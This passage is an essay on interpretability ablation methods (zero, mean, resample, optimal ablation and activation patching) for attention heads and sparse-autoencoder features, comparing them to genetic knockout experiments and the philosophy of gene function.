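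Wang and colleagues based their measure on *logits*, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next word or piece of a word. A higher logit means a higher probability. They subtracted the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer this *logit difference*, because it cancels out the effect of components that make every name more likely. Probabilities are harder to interpret, because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits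 separately.

Let *A*(*x*) be the component's activity on prompt *x*, and let *M*(*x*, *a*) be the measure when that activity is *a*. If *r* is the replacement value, then

effect = *M*(*x*, *A*(*x*)) − *M*(*x*, *r*).

A positive effect means that the original activity raised the measure compared with *r*. Researchers usually average the effect over many prompts. As with Haig's phenotype, a component's effect is defined only relative to a specified alternative. The outcome is also a contrast, here "Mary" rather than "John".

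### Five replacement values

Researchers use several standard replacement values, and each one tests a different claim.

| Method | Replacement value *r* | Claim: the head's own output raises the score, rather than… |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero ablation** | 0 | …no output at all |
| **Mean ablation** | The average of *A*(*x*′) over a reference set of prompts | …its average output on those prompts |
| **Resample ablation** | *A*(*x*′), for a prompt *x*′ drawn at random | …its output on some other prompt |
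| **Optimal ablation** | The constant *a*\* that does the least damage on average | …the best fixed output anyone could give it |
| **Activation patching from a matched prompt** | *A*(*x̃*), where *x̃* differs from *x* in one respect | …its output if that one thing had been different |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value. Later layers may have come to rely on a head's average output. Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) explain this by splitting a head's output into an average part and a part that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the second. Park and colleagues still used zero ablation because they wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is completely off. They also found it hard to build a suitable reference set for long solutions to maths problems.

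The result of mean ablation depends heavily on the reference set, because the average preserves whatever its prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as their original sentences but with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would still have contained the information that one name appears twice, which helps the model find the answer.

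Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one the head produces on another prompt, so the replacement can carry information about the wrong prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes *deletion*, which removes information about the prompt, from *spoofing*, which inserts false or inconsistent information. Both can damage the answer. If the replacement output carries the name "Alice" from another prompt, the model loses "Mary" and may also answer "Alice".

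Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. They look for the constant *a* that minimises

E[*L*(*N*(*X*, *a*), *N*(*X*))],

where *N*(*X*) is the network's normal output on a random prompt *X*, *N*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component held at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. In practice they start from the mean and let a computer improve it in small steps. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement is just a mixture of constants, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Since a constant already deletes everything the component says about the particular prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

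Replacing a component's output with the best constant is a good way to measure how much the network depends on the component's information. But that constant may be a value the component never produces, and it can change with the prompts. The genetic equivalent would be comparing an allele with the best single substitute anyone could design.

Activation patching from a matched prompt tests a narrower claim. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's activity, and copies it into the run on the Colosseum prompt. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the component carries information about the landmark. Copying the activity from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead tests whether the component carries information about the language. The claim being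 tested therefore depends on which prompt the activity is copied from, even when the component and the original prompt stay the same.

The result also depends on which run receives the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from the changed prompt into the original "noising", and copying the other way "denoising". Suppose either of two heads is enough for the right answer. Noising one head then doesn't change the answer, because the other is still enough, while denoising either one restores it. The same is true of Morgan's flies. Replacing one + with *pr* in a +/+ fly leaves its eyes red, but replacing one *pr* with + in a *pr*/*pr* fly changes its eyes from purple to red.

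### Two heads and a verb

A small invented network shows how much the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. The network must choose "is" after a singular subject, such as "the key", and "are" after a plural one. The score is the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are".

Head 1 adds 2 + 1.5*x* to the score, where *x* is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural, so it adds 3.5 or 0.5 respectively. Head 2 always adds 4, and the rest of the network always subtracts 6. The total is 1.5 for a singular subject and −1.5 for a plural one, so the network produces the right verb each time. The table gives the effects on a singular prompt, with singular and plural subjects equally common in the reference set.

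| Replacement value | Effect of head 1 | Effect of head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.5 − 0 = 3.5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Mean | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Activity from a plural prompt | 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Activity from another singular noun | 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Head 2 matters more under zero ablation. Without it, the score on a singular prompt falls to −2.5 and the network chooses "are". On a plural prompt the score falls to −5.5, and the network still correctly chooses "are". Head 2 does exactly the same thing whatever the subject is, but a researcher who counted right answers might call it a head for singular verbs, because removing it makes the network wrong on every singular prompt and no plural one.

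The zero-ablation result is still correct. Compared with no output, head 2 makes "is" more likely, and in that sense it is for "is" rather than "are". But it does not follow that the head carries information about number.

Mean ablation reverses the ranking because head 2's output always equals its average. The reversal shows that head 1's output varies, but not necessarily why. If the reference prompts also differed in length or tense, head 1 might be responding to one of those differences.

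In this network, only the two patching tests together show that head 1 carries the subject's grammatical number. Copying head 1's activity from a plural prompt lowers the score by 3, to −1.5, the same score the network gives for a plural subject. Copying it from a prompt with a different singular noun leaves the score unchanged, so head 1 isn't responding to the particular noun.

Resample ablation would give head 1 an effect of 0 half the time and 3 the other half, averaging 1.5. Optimal ablation would also give 1.5 if we measure damage by the squared change in score, because the best constant is then the mean. The three methods give the same result because the score in this example is a simple sum. In a real network, each replacement can affect later layers differently.

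A researcher can also put the matched contrast into the measure by taking the difference between the scores on singular and plural prompts. This difference is normally 3 points. With head 1 set to zero, both prompts score −2 and the difference disappears. With head 2 set to zero, they score −2.5 and −5.5, and the difference is still 3. So zero ablation can identify head 1 if the researcher measures this difference.

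Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use a measure like this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They change how often two symbols appear in a prompt, record how far this shifts the model's preference between two answers, and test how much of the shift disappears when they set some heads' outputs to zero. Because zeroing a head may simply disrupt the model, they also try replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite kind of prompt.

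Tests of subject–verb agreement in real models give less clear results. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating part of the attention block in layer 6 reduced performance the most. In the larger GPT-2 medium, similar tests didn't identify any particular part.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A single head can contribute to several unrelated behaviours, so researchers often look for smaller units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and its strength on a prompt is how much of it the autoencoder uses. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents from the texts on which it is strong.

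Researchers usually test a feature by setting its strength to zero. Li and Janson list a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues among the studies that use this method, called zero ablation. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution and should leave the rest of the activity unchanged, including any part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Setting a feature to zero is less arbitrary than setting a head's output to zero, because most features are already zero on most texts. But a particular feature may not be zero on prompts like the one under test.

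Suppose that one feature has a strength of 3 when the subject is singular and 0 when it is plural, that another has a strength of 4 whenever the subject is a noun, and that each adds its strength to the score for "is". On a prompt with a singular noun as its subject, setting each feature to zero separately lowers the score by 3 and 4 respectively. Replacing their strengths with those from a matched plural prompt lowers it by 3 and 0. The results are the same for the first feature because its strength on the plural prompt is zero, but differ for the second because its strength there is still 4. Setting a feature to zero can therefore substitute for using its strength from the matched prompt only if the feature is off on that prompt.

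Mean ablation would set the first feature to 1.5 if singular and plural subjects were equally common. The feature never has that strength in this example, just as no allele at the *white* locus added the 5.4 units of pigment used as an average alternative.

Zeroing a feature also changes nothing on prompts where it is already off, so to find out whether the singular feature would produce "is" after a plural subject, a researcher has to switch it on there. This is closer to the experiment that activated *eyeless* in a fly's wings and legs than to a comparison with a damaged gene. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers can patch features as well as heads, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tests single directions by copying them between prompts.

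The matched prompt must hold constant anything that might mislead the researcher. Park and colleagues cite a warning that many supposed reasoning features may just respond to the words people use when they reason. If so, comparing a reasoned answer with a blunt one would not separate reasoning from phrases like "let me check".

### What corresponds to what

Much of the vocabulary for genes has a counterpart in these tests.

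| Claim about a gene | Claim about a network |
|---|---|
| Locus | Component, such as a head or feature |
| Allele in question | The component's original activity |
| Alternative allele | Replacement value |
| Standard environment | The distribution of prompts, and the rest of the network |
| Feasible variants | Activity that the component produces on real inputs |
| Trait, such as purple rather than red eyes | Output measure, such as "is" rather than "are" |

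The interpretability paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes setting a head to zero as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment", in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. The pairings in the table extend that comparison and do not come from the paper.

"Knockout" is now a common term in the field but has no single meaning, so "we knocked out this head" doesn't identify the alternative to the head's normal activity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocks out heads by replacing their activity with zeros, while Wang and colleagues use averages. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) also uses averages, because zeros seemed to disrupt the model too much. A zero is most like the broken allele of the *white* gene that gives white eyes, and activity from another prompt is more like the partly working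 allele that gives orange eyes.

Researchers also name some heads after what goes wrong without them, as geneticists did with the gene *white*. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "multigram heads" for heads whose removal tends to spoil the prediction of common word sequences. Such names can be as misleading as a "life gene". When Park and colleagues zeroed heads involved in trivia questions, one small model scored zero on each of four maths and science tests, but this is a poor reason to call those heads "heads for maths".

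Sterelny and Kitcher limited the alternatives at a locus to feasible variants, roughly those a species carries or could easily acquire. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a similar limit for networks. They take two opposite prompts and place every replacement value on a scale, where +1 is the component's original activity, −1 its activity on the other prompt, and 0 the midpoint. They treat the range from −1 to +1 as natural.

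For head 1 in the invented network, patching from a plural prompt is at −1 and the mean is at 0. Zero ablation is at (0 − 2)/1.5, or about −1.33, so it pushes head 1 further from "singular" than any plural subject does. Head 2 has no scale because its activity is the same on both prompts. It resembles a locus where every fly has the same allele. Such a locus can be essential without being an actual difference maker in Waters's sense.

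The prompts play part of the role that a standard environment plays in claims about genes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) treats the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour, since a component can behave differently on different sets of texts. The paper's claims specify how the network is described, which parts matter, how difference is measured, and which pairs of prompts to compare.

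They test such a claim by replacing the activity of every part that the claim implies is unimportant. To test the claim that only head 1 matters for number, they would give the rest of the network its activity from a plural prompt. The score on the singular prompt would stay at 1.5, so the claim would explain the whole difference. If the claim named head 2 instead, replacing head 1's activity would move the score to −1.5, and the claim would explain none of the difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that this kind of test finds *which* parts matter, not what they compute. Morgan's crosses were limited in the same way, since they showed which genes mattered for a trait but not what those genes did.

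The rest of the network is the other part of the environment, and researchers must decide how much of it can change in response to the ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* distinguishes a full ablation, which removes all of a head's influence, from a "pattern-preserving" one, which keeps later heads attending to the same places in the text. In Haig's terms, a change in where later heads attend is part of the ablated head's phenotype in a full ablation. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher holds those attention patterns fixed, which makes them part of the environment.

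The comparison with genes is weakest where it treats activity as an allele. An organism normally keeps its alleles for life, but a head's activity changes with every prompt. The head's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same. Giving the head different weights and testing it on many prompts might be a closer match to swapping alleles. Patching changes what the head does on one prompt at a time, so a general claim about the head needs to be tested on a range of prompts.

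None of these tests shows that a head is for a behaviour in Kaplan and Pigliucci's sense either. Showing that would require evidence about why training kept the head as it is. Park and colleagues studied versions of a model saved during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward, and some heads that appeared early later dropped out. This suggests a process a little like selection, but it doesn't show that any particular head lasted because of its effect on the answers.

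## How much the choice of ablation changes the verdict

In the invented network that chose between "is" and "are", head 2 mattered more than head 1 under zero ablation and not at all under mean ablation. An invented example can't show how large this difference is in real networks. Few researchers have tried several replacement values on the same components of a real network. They found that the choice sometimes changes whether a head matters and sometimes makes little difference.

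### Another number, or noise

In an early comparison from 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", replacing N with numbers from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number and favours round ones. The researchers wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads use the first number to predict what comes next.

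An experiment replaced one attention head's activity at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. In one version, the replacement activity came from a run with random noise added to the number in the prompt. In the other, it came from a run with a different number. Fewer heads seemed to matter in the second version.

The table shows the results of ablating heads 5.6 and 6.1, and of ablating all the heads at once. Each figure is the probability that the model continues with a number of any size, which is 88.1% without ablation.

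| Heads replaced | Activity from a run with noise | Activity from a run with another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that these two heads help the model recognise that the text before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but a different number preserves it. So head 5.6 is for continuing with a number when the alternative is noise, but it has almost no effect on whether the model does so when the alternative is another number.

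With every head replaced, the other number changed the model's predictions more than noise did (3.1 against 2.3 on the measure used), because it changed which number the model expected. Noise is therefore not just a stronger form of the same test.

They argue that the shorter list of heads is preferable because swapping in a different number keeps the network closer to its normal activity. They also admit that nobody can check which list is right, since the true mechanism is unknown. But they had asked which heads use the number's *value*, and only the comparison with another number tests that.

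### Zeros and averages

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give nearly the same result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* tests both on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Replacing the heads' activity with zeros reduced GSM8K performance by 40.6 per cent, and replacing it with averages reduced it by 36.3 per cent. On a separate arithmetic test, the falls were 60.2 and 55.4 per cent. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation between random samples of questions. Ablating five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by only about 6 per cent, so the five chosen heads are important with either replacement. But the paper uses zeros in the rest of its experiments, including the search for important heads, so this test doesn't show whether a search using averages would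 have found the same five.

Li and Subramani (2026) reached a similar result in a larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which looked for the components behind six tasks, including addition and logic problems, in five models. They mainly ablated components by setting them to zero, and report that their conclusions also hold when they use averages instead.

One of those conclusions is that removing the components identified for a task hurt that task about as much as removing those identified for a different task, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say that a set of components is "for" addition. The difference in accuracy between the two removals averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding components and 5.4 with another. The choice of method also greatly affected which components were found. The two methods' sets for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23,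 on a scale where 1 means identical, while one method's sets for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

In reasoning models, zeroing heads and replacing their outputs with averages gave less similar results. Park and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained with the help of a larger one. They compared new heads, which had become active during that training, with old heads, which were active only in the original model. On problems from the AMC, a school maths competition, the model normally scored 66.2. Zeroing the new heads lowered this to 59.0, and zeroing the old ones to 53.0. In a pilot with averages, removing five heads from either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50.

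So replacing outputs with zeros separated the groups, but using averages did not. The comparison is loose because the starting scores differ and the pilot's figures are rounded. Park and colleagues attribute the result with averages to the lack of a good reference set for computing them. They may be right, but it is also possible that both groups carry equally useful information and that zeroing does extra harm by removing their average output. The separation alone doesn't show that zeroing is the more accurate test.

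How much the effect of replacing values with zeros differs from that of replacing them with their average depends partly on how far the average is from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes damage to a model's weights rather than its activity. Replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix had almost the same effect as replacing them with zeros, because that average was tiny. Using the average of a single row or column, which was still small, made the generated text vary more.

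### Why patching and ablation can disagree

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, even in a very simple network. Suppose there are two prompts, A and B, and a component adds *βα*(*x*) to the score on prompt *x*, where *α*(*x*) is how active the component is and *β* is the effect of each unit of activity.

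- Copying the component's activity from A into the run on B changes B's score by *β*[*α*(A) − *α*(B)].
- Removing the component changes B's score by −*βα*(B).

The first quantity depends on how the component's activity differs between the prompts, and the second depends only on its activity on B. Either can be large while the other is small.

Khemais shows how much the results of patching and ablation can differ, using an example that works for any number of components from two up. In the version with three heads, each head adds 1 to the score on prompt A and subtracts 0.5 on prompt B, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 on both, so the totals are 3.5 and −1. The model gives one answer when the score is positive and another when it is negative. Patching any one head, by copying its activity from A into the run on B, raises B's score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Ablating any one head raises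 B's score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that each head controls the answer, while one who used only ablation would conclude that none of them is needed.

Patching and ablation can disagree because patching replaces a head's activity with its activity from A, while ablation replaces it with zero. Likewise, comparing the red-eye allele at *white* with the orange one doesn't show how it compares with the broken one. This difference in alternatives is a more basic reason than redundancy, which Khemais blames. Redundancy means that several heads carry the same information, and it does explain why removing all three heads changes the answer (the score becomes 0.5) when removing one does not. But the two methods can disagree without it. Suppose there is only one such head, and the rest of the network subtracts 0.5, so the scores are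 0.5 on A and −1 on B. Copying the head's activity from A into the run on B changes the answer, but removing the head from that run doesn't.

The proof assumes that components add to the score independently. In a real network, removing one head can change what later components do. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, the simple theory predicted the effects of ablation less well when such interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. The full set showed no clean cut-off between cases where the theory worked and cases where it failed, although the first 14 ablations had suggested one.

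TabPFN-2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is a more realistic case. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a version with 18 layers and three heads of the relevant kind in each. On tables where the answer was *a* × *b* + *c*, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, where it changed predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any other head in any layer. When they instead altered some inputs and tried to repair the predictions by copying in activity from a normal run, head 2 had its largest effect in layer 6.

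The two tests picked out different components, head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6. The paper describes them as one head that is most necessary in one layer and most able to restore the prediction in another, but heads in different layers are separate components even when they have the same number. The tests also differ in more than the replacement value, because one disturbs a normal run and the other repairs a disturbed one.

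On a second artificial dataset with 50 input columns, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16 instead. Copying in normal activity was meant to bring the prediction closer to the normal answer, but it sometimes moved it further away. For head 1 in layer 17, it widened the gap by about a quarter. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that two artificial datasets are too few to show how TabPFN generally works.

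Patching and zeroing can also agree. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested 17 language models on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They ranked the heads by several measures, including how much patching them helped the model answer, how well their activity represented the abstract pattern, and how closely that activity resembled brain recordings from people doing the same task. They then compared the damage from zeroing the top heads in each ranking with the damage from zeroing random heads.

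| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when patched | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Resemblance to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Pinier and colleagues varied how they chose the heads but always replaced them with zeros, so their results don't directly compare replacement values. On this task, the heads with the largest effects under patching were also the ones whose removal did the most harm. The results also show that a head can represent a pattern well without being among the heads most important for completing it.

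### Zeros in the wrong place

Huang's audit of head ablation found an even larger disagreement, but it came from where the activity was zeroed, not from the choice of alternative. On a task where GPT-2 small had to copy a word from earlier in the text, Huang tried to ablate each head by zeroing part of the activity either before or after the step that mixes the heads' outputs. The two sets of effects were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

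Both methods replaced values with zeros, but only the first removed a head. The second is like trying to disable one gene and damaging parts of many others. Huang found the second method in existing code, so some published claims about heads may depend on the same mistake.

Even the correct method did not clearly show what the heads did. The five heads it ranked highest mattered far more for copying than random heads did. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it weakened further when Huang repeated the test with more examples.

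### Features

Studies that compare replacement values for features are harder to find. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares setting a feature to zero with reducing it to 90 per cent of its normal strength. Many sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, zeroing one feature changed which features a later autoencoder kept. The smaller reduction did so in only 19 to 25 per cent.

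A diagram of how features affect one another may therefore be accurate for small changes but wrong about what happens when a researcher removes a feature. This mismatch is partly due to the autoencoder's cut-off. A feature just below it counts as zero, and a slight push makes the feature jump to a substantial value. In an autoencoder without such jumps, features that switched on or off accounted for 5 per cent of the measured change, compared with 73 to 84 per cent in the others.

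Researchers often choose a feature because it is active when a behaviour occurs, much as an association study picks out alleles that are common in people with a trait. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such correlations predict an intervention's effect. In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that their method ranked first hardly changed the answer. Zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the general pattern is similar. Across four models, predictions from correlation got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. These figures are below half partly because the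 study counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Predictions from the network's *gradient*, which gives the effect of a very small change, were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

Guo and colleagues also prove that researchers can't always determine what an intervention would do from normal runs, however many they record. Normal activity varies only in certain directions, and two networks can behave identically along those directions but differently along others. For example, head 2 in the invented network always adds 4, so normal runs can't show what the network would do if head 2 added 0.

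How far a replacement goes beyond normal activity also matters. When Guo and colleagues pushed features by an amount based on the highest activity they had observed, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect. When they pushed five times as far, the gradient's estimate of the effect was wrong by more than half for most features.

### The case for each default

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defends zero ablation as a clear test of whether a network needs a head. Zero is also the same in every study, so researchers don't have to choose a reference set. Zero ablation is the natural choice for someone who wants to delete heads to make a model smaller, because the deleted heads will contribute nothing. Park and colleagues treat a large drop after zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete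 removal.

The usual objection to zero ablation is that a head's output may never be zero when the network runs normally. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that would not occur naturally and often gives noisy results. Mean ablation reduces this risk and isolates the effect of the head's *variation*, but it needs a reference set to average over, and the average may also be unnatural.

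Resampling and patching use activity that the head produced on some text, but the copied activity may conflict with the rest of the run, as seems to have happened in TabPFN.

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce such conflicts. But the best replacement constant depends on how the researcher measures damage, and finding it takes extra computation.

No single method is the right default for all of these purposes. When researchers call something "a head for singular verbs", though, they usually mean that it responds to singular subjects, and patching from a matched prompt tests that most directly. Zeroing supports a different claim, that the network does worse without the head. The choice can also change which methods of finding important components look best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some methods that did well in tests with copied activity did much worse in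 tests with zeros.

### How far the comparison with genes holds

The comparison with genes works best for heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small. We can say whether either head is "for" predicting a number only after specifying what would replace its activity. The answer is then a matter of fact, but it can be yes for one replacement and no for another, as it was for the orange-eye allele.

The comparison is weaker where genetics relies on alternatives that already exist. Morgan's flies carried + and *pr* before anyone crossed them, and naming a population also limits the alternatives and fixes how common each one is. For an attention head, the closest equivalent of a population is the range of activity it produces on a collection of texts. Resample ablation draws from that range, so its result is an average somewhat like Fisher's. But the researcher usually writes the texts, often to study a single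 behaviour, so the population is partly the researcher's creation.

Another difference is that sexual reproduction puts alleles into new combinations in every generation, so an allele that worked only alongside a few rare alleles would have trouble spreading. Ordinary training, by contrast, never combines one head's activity on one text with another head's activity on a different text. Patching does, so it can put a network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, even when each part of that state did occur. Some training methods switch off random parts of the activity, though, which may make a network less sensitive to missing parts.

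The timing of the change also matters. A fly with two copies of *pr* has had them since it was a fertilised egg, and its eyes developed with them. An ablation changes a trained network while it is running, which is more like giving an adult animal a drug that blocks one of its proteins. A network trained without the head would be a closer match to a mutant, but its other heads might well have learned to perform the missing head's function.

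Artificial replacements can still be useful. Geneticists create alternatives too, and learned a great deal from doing so with *FTO* and *eyeless*. An ablation with an unnatural value can show what happens with that value, but it is a mistake to assume that the head makes the same difference when the network is running normally. Weber's rule about biologically normal changes guards against a similar mistake in biology.

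### Whether training can give a head a function

For Kaplan and Pigliucci, a gene is for a trait only if selection has recently kept the gene because of that trait. Training might do something comparable for a head. During training, a computer repeatedly calculates how slight changes to each weight would affect the network's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. If a head copies names because changes that made it do so reduced errors, then copying names helps explain why the head is the way it is, which is the kind of explanation that a function requires.

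Training differs from natural selection in that it usually involves one network, not a population of competitors, and the computer calculates the effects of small changes without trying each one. Parts of a network could still have functions, since Griffiths already counts selection that *would* have acted on variants that never arose. But these differences affect which alternative is relevant. Training favours one set of weights over slightly different ones, and neither zeroing a head nor patching it makes that comparison.

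It is also unclear what keeps a head in place once it has formed. Many training methods include *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights unless reducing errors pushes them back up. A useless head should then fade, as the eyes of mole rats have, so its survival would be some evidence that it is useful. Without weight decay, a useless head could last indefinitely.

The strongest evidence for something like selection comes from Park and colleagues, who describe reinforcement learning as activating heads and pruning those that don't help. When they trained the same model on worked solutions instead, most of the newly active heads stayed active until the end of training. But "pruned" means only that a head's estimated importance fell below a threshold. The head is still in the network and may become important again.

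Their other results make it hard to say which effect the reward favoured. They took the heads that had become active after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on GSM8K and changed their strength in the original model. Strengthening them by 30 per cent raised the model's score on the MATH problem set from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it to 63. Halving them also cut the score on AIME, a harder competition, from 13.3 to 3.3, although AIME had only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems. Since both strengthening and weakening the heads raised the MATH score, it is difficult to argue that training kept them at their present strength because it helped with such problems.

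Training can also produce regular behaviour with no obvious use. Pinier and colleagues found many heads that attend to whichever item in a pattern appears only once. They followed a set of these heads through 19 saved versions of a small model, Pythia-1.4B. The heads' attention steadily approached its final form, but their measured contribution to predicting repeated sequences stayed low. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, removing such heads did no more harm than removing random ones on any of eight other tasks. The attention pattern could be a side-effect in Haig's sense, or it could help with something nobody has tested.

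Li and Subramani checked how consistently the model OLMo-2-1B used the same components for different examples of a task as training progressed. Consistency was highest early on and then declined, though it might be expected to grow if training maintained particular components for particular tasks. However, the model did little better than chance for most of its training, so there was hardly any ability to attribute to the components.

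None of these studies ran a direct test, which would resemble the laboratory evolution that Kaplan and Pigliucci recommend for plants and flies. Researchers could continue training many copies of a network and, in half of them, prevent the head's effect on the answer from influencing how its weights change. If the head kept its behaviour in the normal copies and lost it in the others, this would be good evidence that training had been maintaining the head because of that effect.
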